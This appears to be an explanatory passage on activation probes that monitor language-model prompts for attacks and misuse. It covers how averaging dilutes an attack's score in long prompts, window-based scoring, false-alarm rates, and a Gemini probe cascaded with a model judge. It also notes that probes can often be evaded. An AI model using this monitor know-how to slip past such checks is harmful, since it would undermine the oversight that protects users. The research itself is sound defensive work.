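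Averaging fails on long prompts because the harmless text dilutes the attack's score. Suppose an attack takes up 100 tokens that each score 5, while all other tokens score −1. The average is 2 in a prompt of 200 tokens, but −0.999 in one of 900,000, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no attack. Taking the highest score of any window of tokens avoids this, but longer prompts have more windows that could trigger a false alarm. If one harmless window in 100,000 does so by chance, about 1% of harmless prompts with 1,000 windows would trigger a false alarm, as would nearly every one with 900,000.

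Training the attention probe on long prompts solved most of the problem but took 22 times as much compute as training it on short ones. A probe that used learned weights within short windows did almost as well without training on any long prompts. Varied data can make up for a poor way of combining tokens, but a better way of combining them can sometimes achieve a similar result with less compute.

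Kramár and colleagues also trained their probes on harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as questions about how a past security breach worked. The probe in the last row of the table falsely flagged 6.7% of new requests of this kind, compared with 14.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge. They did not test the same probe without these training examples, so it isn't clear how much they helped. But the result is consistent with the experiments on malicious requests, which suggest that probes need harmless examples that look like harmful ones.

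These findings informed the probes that Google has deployed to monitor user-facing versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues also cite two Anthropic papers by Cunningham and colleagues (2025, 2026) as evidence that probes are a promising and inexpensive way to detect misuse. All of this work concerns broad categories of content that developers can define in advance and illustrate with many examples, so it doesn't test whether a probe can apply a policy that a customer has just written.

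Even in this setting, probes work best together with a language model. The Google researchers' chosen probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. When the probe handled the clear cases and passed the rest, about 8% of requests, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error was lower than for either alone, although the error bars were wide. People who try to evade activation probes can often succeed, which is another reason not to rely on a probe alone.
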